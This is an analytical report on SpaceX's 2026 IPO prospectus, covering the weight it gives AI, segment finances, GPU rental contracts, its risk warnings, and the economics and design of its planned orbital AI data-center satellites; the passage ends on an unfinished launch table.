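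## What does the prospectus say about AI, and what does it warn?

AI brought in only 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, but SpaceX built much of its pitch to investors around it. On the cover of the June 1 version of its S-1, SpaceX lists its main industry as computer programming and data processing (code 7370), although the same official list has a code for guided missiles and space vehicles. The code makes little practical difference to investors, but the rest of the document also emphasizes AI. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* found that 47% of the terms relating to a particular business segment were about AI. Seven of the company's 12 growth strategies were also about AI.

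SpaceX also estimates its "total addressable market" at $28.5 trillion. This is everything customers might spend, with any company, on the kinds of products SpaceX sells or hopes to sell. SpaceX believes it is the largest such market in human history. AI makes up 93% of the estimate.

| Market | SpaceX's estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI: enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
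| AI: infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| AI: consumer subscriptions | $760 billion | 3% |
| AI: digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |
| Connectivity | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| Space | $370 billion | 1% |

Four-fifths of the estimated total comes from enterprise applications, or AI software for businesses. SpaceX sells Grok to companies and is working with Tesla on Macrohard, a system of AI agents intended to do the work of an entire software company. But SpaceX admits it has few AI customers compared with some competitors. Computing in orbit would count as infrastructure, a much smaller part of the estimate, although SpaceX argues that cheaper computing would help it sell everything else.

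SpaceX based its estimate of the AI market partly on outside projections of data-center demand, including some from the research institute RAND. It added its own assumptions about prices and how heavily customers would use the computers, and it left out China and Russia. SpaceX warns readers not to give such estimates "undue weight". The warning is sound, since the AI segment's 2025 revenue was only about 1/8,000 of the AI market that SpaceX describes.

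### What the three segments earn

Connectivity's operating profit covered about 63% of the other two segments' losses in 2025, but only about 38% in the first three months of 2026.

| Segment | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2025 | Revenue, January–March 2026 | Operating result, January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4,086 million | −$657 million | $619 million | −$662 million |
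| Connectivity | $11,387 million | $4,423 million | $3,257 million | $1,188 million |
| AI | $3,201 million | −$6,355 million | $818 million | −$2,469 million |
| Whole company | $18,674 million | −$2,589 million | $4,694 million | −$1,943 million |

Press reports disagree about how much xAI lost in 2025. The most reliable figure is the $6.36 billion operating loss in SpaceX's accounts, which was four times the loss in 2024. It includes X as well as Grok, and it covers the whole year because SpaceX restated its past accounts as though the companies had always been one.

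The rocket business also did badly, losing slightly more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. It spent $930 million developing Starship in those three months.

The AI segment was still small in early 2026. Its revenue was $818 million, about a third less than Twitter alone had brought in during the quarter before Musk bought it, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). In the second quarter, the segment's revenue grew to $2.56 billion and its operating loss fell by about half to $1.26 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The rocket business brought in $962 million that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That leaves about $4.3 billion for Starlink, still the largest of the three segments.

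### How an $8 billion profit became a $4.9 billion loss

The $8 billion profit for 2025 that Reuters reported in April was probably the adjusted EBITDA of the Space and Connectivity segments, without xAI. According to SpaceX's segment figures, xAI accounts for only about half of the difference between that profit and the $4.9 billion net loss.

| Step, 2025 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA of Space and Connectivity | | $7.8 billion |
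| Add the AI segment's adjusted EBITDA | −$1.2 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Subtract the AI costs that this measure leaves out | −$5.1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Subtract the same kinds of costs for Space and Connectivity | −$4.1 billion | −$2.6 billion (operating loss) |
| Subtract interest, tax and other items | −$2.3 billion | −$4.9 billion (net loss) |

The two AI steps account for $6.4 billion of the $12.8 billion fall. Most of the rest comes from ordinary costs of the rocket and satellite businesses, which SpaceX would have paid even if it had never bought xAI. Without xAI, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. That is respectable on revenue of $15.5 billion, but less than half of what the April reports suggested.

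### Where the money goes

AI's share of capital spending has risen every year since 2023.

| Capital spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Connectivity | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| AI | $0.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $15.8 billion |
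| AI's share | 10% | 50% | 61% | 76% | 86% |

The figures for April to June come from ICT Business and the earlier ones from SpaceX. SpaceX didn't own xAI before February 2026, so the AI spending up to 2025 was xAI's own. Since then, SpaceX has had to fund the AI spending. Its operations brought in $1.0 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, a tenth of its capital spending, and its cash holdings fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in three months.

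A company must tell investors in its prospectus how it will spend their money. SpaceX listed AI computing infrastructure first, followed by rockets and launch sites, then larger satellite constellations. Anything left over would go to general corporate purposes. SpaceX gave no amounts and reserved "significant flexibility" to change these plans.

The list doesn't mention orbital data centers. They could fit under either AI infrastructure or satellite constellations, so SpaceX is free to spend the money on them, but it hasn't promised to. At the second quarter's rate, AI spending alone would use up everything SpaceX raised in the IPO in about 16 months, so there may not be much left for orbital data centers.

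SpaceX is also paying for AI with new shares. In April it acquired an option to buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in stock. Dropping the option would have cost it $10 billion in fees. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX agreed to the purchase in the second quarter. The number of new shares depends on SpaceX's share price just before the deal closes, so a lower price would dilute existing shareholders more.

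### Renting computers to competitors

In the weeks before its IPO, SpaceX signed two large contracts to rent out computers, both to companies that compete with Grok. The computers run on GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most AI work.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | May 3, 2026 | June 5, 2026 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| End date | May 2029 | June 2029 |
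| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Total fees if the contract runs to the end | About $45 billion | About $30 billion |
| Either side can leave on 90 days' notice | After the first three months | After December 31, 2026 |

SpaceX described the Anthropic contract in the S-1. It announced the Google contract in a supplement four days after the June 1 version, and Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the main terms. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June. Google paid a reduced fee for a similar period before its full fee began in October. If SpaceX hadn't supplied all the GPUs by September 30, or within a one-month grace period after that, Google could end the contract immediately or pay only for the GPUs it had received.

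All of these computers are on the ground. Anthropic's are in the Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. The contracts show that other AI companies will pay SpaceX for computing, but not that anyone will pay for computing done in orbit.

At full price the two contracts bring in about $26 billion a year, well above SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. But both customers can leave quickly. Anthropic has been free to give notice since August, so at any time SpaceX can rely on only about three more months of its fees, or $3.75 billion. Google could give notice in January and leave by April, after paying the full fee for six months, or about $5.5 billion instead of $30 billion.

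Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, pointed out these exit clauses and the gap between the announced totals and what customers have firmly agreed to pay. SpaceX's later results support the point. SiliconANGLE reported that the rental agreements signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion of contracted sales, less than a fifth of the $75 billion that the two contracts could bring in. The exit clauses probably explain most of the difference, because companies normally exclude sales that a customer could still cancel from contracted sales.

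SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice too. It told investors that this lets it take the computers back for its own AI models. The arrangement could therefore end either because Grok does well or because a customer finds something cheaper.

Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU, more than twice the $3,800 Anthropic pays. Google may be getting newer chips, or it may have needed them more urgently. A spokesperson said Google wanted more capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for large organizations, according to Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX*.

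By SiliconANGLE's figures, the new GPU rental contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter. They accounted for nearly 90% of the segment's growth over the previous year. The Next Web overstated their share when it described the segment's revenue as coming almost entirely from renting out GPUs.

SpaceX warned that some of its rental customers spend more cash than they take in and need investors' money to pay their bills. If investors lose interest in AI, SpaceX could lose these customers and have more trouble raising money itself at the same time.

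### Warnings about the satellites

In the summary at the front of the S-1, SpaceX says it believes it has already solved "the hardest part" of developing AI satellites through its work on Starlink. Its list of historic achievements includes the first private liquid-fuel rocket to reach orbit and being the "only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale", even though it hadn't built any.

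The 38-page section on risk factors is much more cautious. SpaceX warns that its plans for orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability". It says the same about making AI chips, settling the Moon and Mars, and technology to enhance human abilities. These projects depend on unproven technologies or on "technologies that do not exist", and their timing may be impossible to determine. SpaceX doesn't specify which missing technologies the satellites need, so the phrase may apply more to a Mars colony than to the satellites.

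Other warnings are more specific to the satellites.

The prospectus warns that the computing hardware could fail in orbit. It has to survive the vibration of launch, repeated heating and cooling, radiation, and collisions with small pieces of rock or debris, and SpaceX can't fully reproduce these conditions in ground tests. Nobody can easily repair a part that fails in orbit, so the computing capacity may be lost permanently. SpaceX doesn't insure its satellites in orbit and doesn't expect to. SpaceX also says that satellites wear out sooner than the computers they carry, so it may have to throw away chips that still work.

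**Starship.** SpaceX says "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". It could launch some early satellites without full reuse, but more slowly and at a higher cost. Its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year would mean lifting about a million metric tons annually, roughly 450 times what it put into orbit in 2025. To fly that often, SpaceX needs heat shields that survive many trips, more launch sites, a lot of fuel and approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches. Current FAA rules don't let Starship return from orbit to its launch site without a waiver.

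The plan requires far more AI chips than SpaceX can get today. The company buys its GPUs order by order, with no long-term supply contracts. It hopes to make some of its own through Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, but either partner can leave.

Cheap solar power is a large part of the case for putting data centers in orbit. SpaceX acknowledges that a breakthrough in energy on Earth, for example in nuclear power, could take away much of that advantage. Slower growth in demand for AI could also weaken the case, because existing data centers might then be enough. Either development could cause the satellites to lose money even if they work as designed.

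SpaceX may give its own satellites priority over additional government contracts and private launch customers. US federal agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, so it could give up reliable income for a much riskier business.

SpaceX also warns about regulators and collisions in crowded orbits. It says a large enough cyberattack could start a chain of collisions that makes its orbits unusable for a long time.

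The warnings about Starship and the chips are the most useful for judging the plan, because outsiders can check them. For example, they can see whether SpaceX starts flying, recovering and quickly reflying whole Starships. The warning about competition from data centers on Earth is harder to test, since their costs will keep changing while SpaceX builds the satellites.

### Warnings about AI on the ground

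SpaceX also warns of risks to xAI's existing business, some of which have already caused trouble. Authorities in the US and other countries are investigating allegations that people used xAI's products to create explicit images of others without their consent, or sexualized images of children. SpaceX also faces lawsuits over these allegations, including proposed class actions. It says that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode increase the risk of such problems, and that it has lost access to some markets in the past.

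Ireland's data protection authority opened a large inquiry in February 2026 into how xAI handles Europeans' personal data, including children's. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission is examining how several companies test the safety of chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. SpaceX is also defending itself against a lawsuit over its use of copyrighted works to train AI models.

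Power is another problem because SpaceX's data centers depend heavily on natural gas turbines. Opponents have brought or threatened lawsuits alleging that the company ran turbines in Southaven without the required permits. SpaceX says it now has the permits, but a court could still revoke them, which would cut off electricity the data centers need. Such problems support SpaceX's argument for moving computing into space, but they also threaten the business that is supposed to pay for the move.

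SpaceX adds that nobody knows how long AI models will keep improving as developers use more computing power. The case for spending so much on AI depends heavily on that improvement continuing. Grok has also had periods of falling downloads and use.

### What Reuters saw in April

The warnings that Reuters reported in April came from an excerpt of the confidential draft. The public version contains nearly the same warnings, but some are stronger.

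| Warning | Draft that Reuters saw | Public version of June 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial viability | Early-stage projects with "unproven technologies" | Adds technologies that don't exist or may need significant advances |
| Projects covered | Orbital computing and industry in space, on the Moon and on other planets | Adds making AI chips, human augmentation, and transport to the Moon and Mars |
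| Conditions in space | Orbital data centers could "malfunction or fail" | Same wording, but covers all satellites and rockets |
| Starship | Delays would limit the growth strategy | Same warning, and names orbital computing as one of the plans at risk |

Reuters' report was therefore accurate, and SpaceX didn't soften its language before the sale. SEC staff may have prompted the additions during their review, or SpaceX's lawyers may have made them on their own, particularly after the press started comparing the draft with Musk's speeches.

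### What risk factors are for

US securities law requires a prospectus to include risk factors, the important things that make the investment risky. SEC rules discourage generic warnings that could apply to any company. As Reuters explained, risk factors inform investors and help protect the company from lawsuits.

SpaceX had good reason to want that protection. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated or left out an important fact, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a forecast proves wrong, the company can argue in court that it gave clear and specific warnings alongside the forecast. Congress gave companies additional protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded IPOs, so warnings matter even more in a first offering.

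SpaceX discloses that several Starship test flights, including the 12th in May 2026, led to official mishap investigations. It may do so because a warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility.

SpaceX's shareholders would find it unusually hard to sue. The company's bylaws ban jury trials and class actions, in which many investors share the cost of a single case. SpaceX concedes that a court might refuse to enforce some of these rules. If the rules hold, someone who bought a few thousand dollars of shares would probably spend more on lawyers than they could recover.

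### Do the warnings contradict Musk?

In January, Musk called data centers in space "a no-brainer" and predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. Reuters contrasted this with SpaceX's warning to the regulator, in its draft prospectus, that the idea might never be commercially viable.

The warnings may instead be routine, and the S-1 itself contains good evidence that they are. SpaceX warned that Starlink's growth depends on more people hearing about the service and accepting it, although its subscribers had doubled to 10.3 million in a year. It also expected its AI investments to take several years to produce a lasting profit, even by the generous measure of adjusted EBITDA. The AI segment's adjusted EBITDA turned positive in the next quarter, at $1.15 billion. One good quarter may not last, especially with customers who can leave on 90 days' notice,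 but SpaceX clearly lists some risks that it expects to overcome.

The warnings are poor evidence that SpaceX secretly expects the satellites to fail. A company can believe a project will probably succeed and still be legally required to explain how it might not. The lawyers were listing what could go wrong, which doesn't contradict Musk's prediction of what he thought would happen.

Some of the warnings go beyond standard language. The prospectus says that the satellites wear out before their computers do, and that the business makes little economic sense at scale without a fully reusable Starship. These statements show what SpaceX thinks has to go right, and Musk's short forecasts left most of those conditions out.

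The S-1 differs most clearly from Musk's forecast of two to three years in the part SpaceX wrote to attract investors. That part says data centers in orbit can "eventually" cost less than those on the ground "over time", but gives no date. SpaceX had a strong reason to include Musk's forecast, since the document was meant to sell $75 billion of shares. Leaving it out suggests that the company didn't want to defend that date in court.

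## Why put AI computers in orbit?

SpaceX's argument for orbit starts with a shortage of electricity on the ground. AI companies want to build data centers faster than power companies can supply them, and many communities don't want the buildings. A satellite would generate its own power from almost constant sunlight. It would need no grid connection, cooling water or land, and it would avoid local opposition.

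In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects building on the ground to get harder as data centers multiply, and building in orbit to get easier. A company building on the ground needs new approvals for every site, but a satellite operator can get permission once and then keep launching. If AI companies eventually want hundreds of gigawatts (GW) of new computing every year, orbit may be the only place with room for it.

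### What limits data centers on the ground

US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year over the next two years, according to SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX also cites an industry estimate that US computing needed 62 GW of power in 2025 but had 49 GW available.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), of the chip and energy analysts SemiAnalysis, report in *US Grid Constraints* that the US adds barely 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on when demand peaks. Data centers have to share that with factories and everyone else, but new data centers alone will need about 21 GW in 2026. The researchers expected the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027.

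According to Forethought, a new data center can wait five years for a grid connection in many parts of the US. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) puts the wait at five to 15 years in the worst areas. Equipment shortages cause some of the delay. A utility may promise 500 megawatts by 2027, then postpone delivery to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner.

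The problem is probably smaller than the queues suggest, though. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT was reviewing requests for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. About 90% of the requests came from data centers. Developers are unlikely to build most of these projects soon, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found no sign of credible development at many of the largest proposed sites.

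Companies can skip the queue by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines, but turbines have waiting lists too. In May 2026, Forethought described backlogs of several years. But a month later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought the limits at the big turbine makers had been "far easier" to overcome than many people feared, because newer suppliers such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä had done well.

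Manufacturers can ease these physical shortages by building more factories. Moratoriums and permits depend on policy, which can change faster in either direction.

In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. In August, Texas governor Greg Abbott paused new grid approvals until ERCOT had audited the planned projects. The pause could delay about 300 large data centers but didn't cover many others (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). Texas had also stopped issuing environmental permits for data centers, but regulators resumed reviewing them in November (KXXV, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

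Local opposition to data centers may outlast any one pause. Only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data center construction in a June poll that KSL cited. Forethought cites an industry estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. Even Loudoun County, Virginia, long a center of the industry, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline that ran alongside DCD's article *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

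Analysts disagree about how much all this will slow construction. Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50% to 60% of capacity would come online as planned, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought headlines about delays were often overblown.

Saving water is a weaker argument for orbit. SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would avoid the large volumes of cooling water that data centers on land use, as Pashankar and Grush (2026) reported in *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space*. But Forethought estimates that even a hundredfold increase in US data centers would probably use a fairly small share of the country's water. A large site can still strain the supply in a dry area, so water may more often affect where a company builds than whether it does. Scientific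 American reported that Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a public catalog of objects in orbit, has doubts about SpaceX's environmental comparison. Solar panels, satellite factories and rockets also have environmental impacts.

### Sunlight in orbit and in the desert

A solar panel produces much more energy in orbit than on the ground. The table compares one square meter of panel in each place. It uses Forethought's assumptions about sunlight and, for the panel on the ground, the standard test intensity of 1,000 watts per square meter.

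| One square meter of panel | Sun-synchronous orbit | Good desert site |
|---|---|---|
| Full sunlight | 1,361 watts | 1,000 watts |
| Share turned into electricity | 20% | 20% |
| Output in full sunlight | 272 watts | 200 watts |
| Average output over the year, as a share of full output | 95% | 28% to 32% |
| Energy in the first year | about 2,270 kWh | about 490 to 560 kWh |

The panel in orbit produces four to 4.6 times as much energy as the one in the desert. Most of the difference comes from nights, clouds and a low Sun in the morning and evening, though the air also absorbs some sunlight.

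SpaceX claims an advantage of "more than five times". That figure would be right for a less sunny site, where average output is below about 26% of the maximum, but it's too high for the best deserts, even when the panels are new. Cheap silicon cells like those on Starlink satellites also wear out quickly in space. If they lose 8% of their output each year, as Forethought assumes, the advantage averages only 3.3 to 3.8 times over a five-year life.

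Some of the satellites may get less sunlight than others. SpaceX applied to use orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator as well as Sun-synchronous ones, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). A satellite 500 km up in a tilted orbit can spend more than a third of each orbit in shadow, so it would need batteries or have to stop working during that time.

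Steady sunlight is a stronger reason to put data centers in orbit than the energy collected per square meter. A data center on the ground that ran only on solar power would need about 80 hours of battery storage to get through nights and bad weather, and the batteries would account for 69% of the cost of its power system. A satellite in constant sunlight could do without nearly all of them. Energy per square meter matters less because deserts have plenty of room for solar panels. Forethought estimates that solar farms for 100 GW of data centers would cover 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers, or around 1% of Texas.

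### Musk's forecasts

Musk has repeatedly predicted that orbit will soon be the cheapest place to run AI.

| Date | Claim | When it should come true |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (date uncertain) | Orbit will be the cheapest way to produce AI computing "within 2 to 3 years" | October 2027 to October 2028 |
| January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos | Data centers in space are "a no-brainer" and will be cheapest in two years, "maybe three at the latest" | January 2028 to January 2029 |
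| February 2026, in the merger memo | Cheapest within two to three years | February 2028 to February 2029 |
| June 2026, in the prospectus | The Sun is "the only truly scalable solution" | No date |

The October date comes from *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) and may be a mistake, since the forecast closely matches the one in the February memo. Pashankar and Grush quoted the Davos remarks.

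SpaceX's own schedule makes these forecasts hard to believe. The company expects to start launching AI satellites "as early as 2028", so computing in orbit would have to become cheaper than computing on the ground almost as soon as the first ones arrived. By then, SpaceX would have had little time to build the satellites in bulk or learn how often they fail.

In its prospectus, SpaceX calls the Sun the only truly scalable answer to limits on energy on Earth, then argues that panels collect solar energy better in space. The first claim supports solar power in general, including a solar farm in Texas. The case for orbit depends on whether the extra sunlight is worth the trouble of putting the computers there.

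### How much is cheap power worth?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. A 1 GW data center costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year, according to van Berkel. Over five years, roughly the working life of the chips, electricity makes up 5% to 8% of the total cost. Free solar power would therefore save an AI company fairly little, and the company would have to pay for rockets and satellites to get it.

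Getting power sooner can be worth far more than getting it at a lower price. The GPUs that Anthropic rents from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month probably draw around half a gigawatt, judging by the power use SpaceX reports for its own clusters. At van Berkel's prices, their electricity would cost about $300 million a year. If the GPUs had started a month late, SpaceX would have lost $1.25 billion in rent, about four times that yearly electricity cost. The rent isn't all profit, but the comparison shows why an AI company might pay more for power that is available now.

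SpaceX makes this argument too, telling investors that orbit could "accelerate time to power" and let it switch on the newest chips before its competitors. Speed is a better reason for the satellites than cheap electricity, but it only holds if launching them is faster than building data centers on the ground.

So far, SpaceX has built data centers on the ground very quickly. It says a new 100-megawatt data center usually takes about two years, but it brought the first 130 megawatts of its Colossus data center online in 122 days, inside an old factory. The first 210 megawatts of Colossus II took 91 days, and another 220 megawatts took 64. SpaceX got around slow grid connections partly by generating power on site.

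### Could power on the ground grow fast enough?

On-site gas power is already the main alternative to waiting for a grid connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, and demand for the equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. Many large developers were planning sites of 5 GW or more in Texas, where gas permits are easier to get.

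A data center can do without the grid at little extra cost. Forethought put the total five-year cost of 1 GW of computing on the ground, including the chips, at $37.6 billion with grid power, $36.8 billion with solar panels and gas backup, and $42.5 billion with solar panels and batteries alone. The last option costs 13% more than grid power and needs a lot of land, but it avoids the grid queue, the wait for turbines, and complaints from neighbors about exhaust.

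Nuclear power is steady and takes up little land, but new reactors are slow to build. The two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia each took about ten years. Nuclear power could matter a great deal in the late 2030s, but reactors ordered now probably won't help with the shortage in 2028.

SpaceX replies that none of this can keep up for long, because it expects demand for computing to outgrow the Earth's "finite resources". *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) cites projections that US data centers will need more than 100 GW by 2035 and that AI worldwide could eventually need close to 1,000 GW. Generating that much power from gas would require many more turbines and pipelines, and opposition might grow with every new site.

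This reply is stronger for the 2030s than for the next few years. Forethought concluded that no limit on the ground was yet enough to stop construction, and that orbit was unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that US data center construction would grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030, mostly by using on-site power. Space Daily pointed out that a company could get a few servers into orbit before a rival gets its grid connection and still not match a large data center.

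If more states followed New York and kept their moratoriums, orbit might become attractive even at a higher price. But companies could instead build in other states or countries, and a plan that needs thousands of rocket launches a year may also face opposition.

Putting data centers in orbit also doesn't increase the supply of chips. SpaceX lists chip manufacturing, along with power and data center construction, as one of the main limits on AI's growth. Forethought thinks that by the time Starship can launch satellites cheaply and often enough, chips may be the tighter limit. SpaceX could then have too few chips to use the solar power available in orbit.

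## What does SpaceX plan to build and launch?

SpaceX plans to start with a satellite called AI1, which would carry about one cabinet of AI chips. It eventually plans to have up to a million satellites in orbit. Musk presented AI1 on June 8, 2026, three days before SpaceX priced its shares. He called the design a draft, so it may change.

### The AI1 satellite

*Starmind*, SpaceX's web page about the project, gives the average power of AI1's chips as 120 kilowatts and the peak as 150. Reports differ on AI1's power because some use the average and others the peak. The average is roughly what 100 American homes use. Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, said the company based the average on experience with xAI's computers, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026).

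| Feature | AI1 |
|---|---|
| Power for the chips | 120 kW on average, 150 kW at peak |
| Width with panels unfolded | 70 meters |
| Height when unfolded | 20 meters |
| Output of the solar panels | 150 kW, or 250 watts per square meter |
| Radiator | 110 square meters |
| Computing power per ton | 70 kW |
| Data links | Lasers to other satellites, including Starlink |

AI1 is slightly wider than the largest Boeing 747, and most of that width is solar panel. The panels would generate 250 watts per square meter, so the satellite needs 600 square meters of them, a little more than the area of two tennis courts. They would turn about 18% of the sunlight into electricity, which is ordinary for silicon cells.

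The panels produce only as much power as the chips use at their peak, leaving nothing for pumps, lasers and thrusters, so AI1 would need batteries at peak load. At average load, it has 30 kilowatts to spare. But if the panels lose 8% of their output each year as they wear out in space, as Forethought assumes, they would fall below the average load of 120 kilowatts in the third year, unless SpaceX has already allowed for wear in its 150-kilowatt figure.

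Liquid carries heat from the chips to the radiator, which stands edge-on to the Sun and gives off heat from both faces. SpaceX expects it to shed about 1,400 watts per square meter, or 154 kilowatts in total. That would be barely enough for the peak heat load, if the radiator works as well as SpaceX hopes.

SpaceX gives AI1's power per ton but not its mass. The ratio implies a mass of about 1.7 tons if it refers to average power, or 2.1 tons if it refers to peak power. Either would be light for a satellite with this much equipment. SpaceX wants later satellites to have even more power per ton, and the launch plans in its prospectus assume more than 100 kilowatts per metric ton.

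Musk compared the chips on AI1 to one GB300 rack, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia GPUs that draws about 140 kilowatts on the ground, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. In August, *Starmind AI1* (Schock, 2026) relayed a German report that the satellite would carry an adapted version of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, but SpaceX says AI1 can take chips from any supplier. *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* (Kenney, 2026) reported that SpaceX would make the rest of the satellite's power system itself.

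Musk also argued that AI1 is "much simpler than a Starlink satellite" because it doesn't need Starlink's complex antennas. He may be right about the radio equipment, but AI1's main difficulties are keeping a rack of chips cool and keeping it working for years without repairs.

### How a request would travel

If someone in Chicago asked Grok something and SpaceX sent the question to orbit, the satellite would already have a copy of the model on board.

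1. The question travels over the internet to a ground station, which sends it by radio to a Starlink satellite. A Starlink customer's dish could also send it up directly.
2. Starlink satellites pass the question along by laser until it reaches an AI1 with free chips.
3. The chips on AI1 run the model and produce an answer.
4. AI1 sends the answer by laser to a Starlink satellite, possibly a different one, because they have all moved in the meantime.
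5. Starlink sends the answer down by radio, and the internet carries it the rest of the way to Chicago.

One rack can hold a large model, so a single satellite could often produce a chatbot's answer by itself. The distance would add little delay. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so even a route of 10,000 km each way would add less than a tenth of a second to an answer that often takes several seconds.

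The AI satellites would rarely use radio. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to objectors at the FCC, describes radio as a backup for tracking and controlling the satellites. The plan therefore depends on Starlink to carry nearly all the traffic between the AI satellites and the ground.

### Where the satellites would go

SpaceX originally asked to use altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km. The licence that the FCC granted in November covers 500 to 1,002 km, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). The upper limit matches an example layout of four satellite groups that SpaceX gave the FCC in March.

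| Altitude | Type of orbit | Layers | Rings in each layer | Satellites in each ring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | Tilted about 30° from the equator | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | Sun-synchronous | 22 | 1 | 11,131 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | Tilted about 30° from the equator | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | Sun-synchronous | 22 | 1 | 11,539 | 253,858 |
| All groups | | 94 | | | 998,240 |

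The Sun-synchronous rings would be crowded. With more than 11,000 satellites in a single ring, each would fly about 4 km behind the next. They would move at about 7.5 km a second, so a satellite would pass any given point on the ring roughly every half second.

Only half of the satellites would be in these sunny orbits, although SpaceX's web page describes AI1 as flying in Sun-synchronous orbit with continuous power. The other half would be in shadow about a third of the time. SpaceX told the FCC that it would use different satellite versions in different orbits, so those in tilted orbits may get batteries and larger panels.

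One likely reason for the tilted orbits is that they are easier to reach. A rocket that flies east from Texas or Florida gets a push from the Earth's rotation, so it can carry more than it could on a near-polar path.

Tech Times reported that AI1 would fly at roughly 600 km. The licence allows this altitude, but it is lower than any group in the example layout. SpaceX may want its first satellites lower because thicker air would bring down a failed satellite sooner.

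### From one data center to a million satellites

SpaceX would need about 7,900 AI1 satellites at average power, or 6,300 at peak power, to match the power draw of the computing equipment at Colossus II, its ground data center in the Memphis area. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that this equipment could draw 946 megawatts, more than at any other AI data center then operating.

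At 70 kilowatts per metric ton, an orbital version of Colossus II would weigh about 13,500 tons. SpaceX had put about 7,400 tons into orbit in total by March 2026, according to its prospectus. Starship could launch the data center in 135 flights of 100 tons each. It has made only 15 test flights so far, but SpaceX's Falcon rockets make more than 135 flights every year.

A million satellites averaging 120 kilowatts each would provide 120 GW, 127 times the power of Colossus II. If the half in tilted orbits stopped working whenever they were in shadow, the average total would drop to about 100 GW.

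SpaceX would also have to keep replacing the satellites. If each lasts five years, maintaining a million would take 200,000 new ones a year, or about 550 a day. At that rate, SpaceX would launch 10,000 satellites every 18 days. It took nearly seven years to launch its first 10,000 Starlink satellites, reaching that total in March 2026, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026).

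SpaceX has an even larger goal of adding 100 GW of computing in orbit every year. At 100 kilowatts per metric ton, that would take a million metric tons of satellites a year. SpaceX says this would mean thousands of launches. The exact number depends on how much Starship can carry, and SpaceX wants future versions to carry 200 metric tons, twice the current target.

| Task | Metric tons a year | Flights a year at 100 tons | Flights a year at 200 tons |
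|---|---|---|---|
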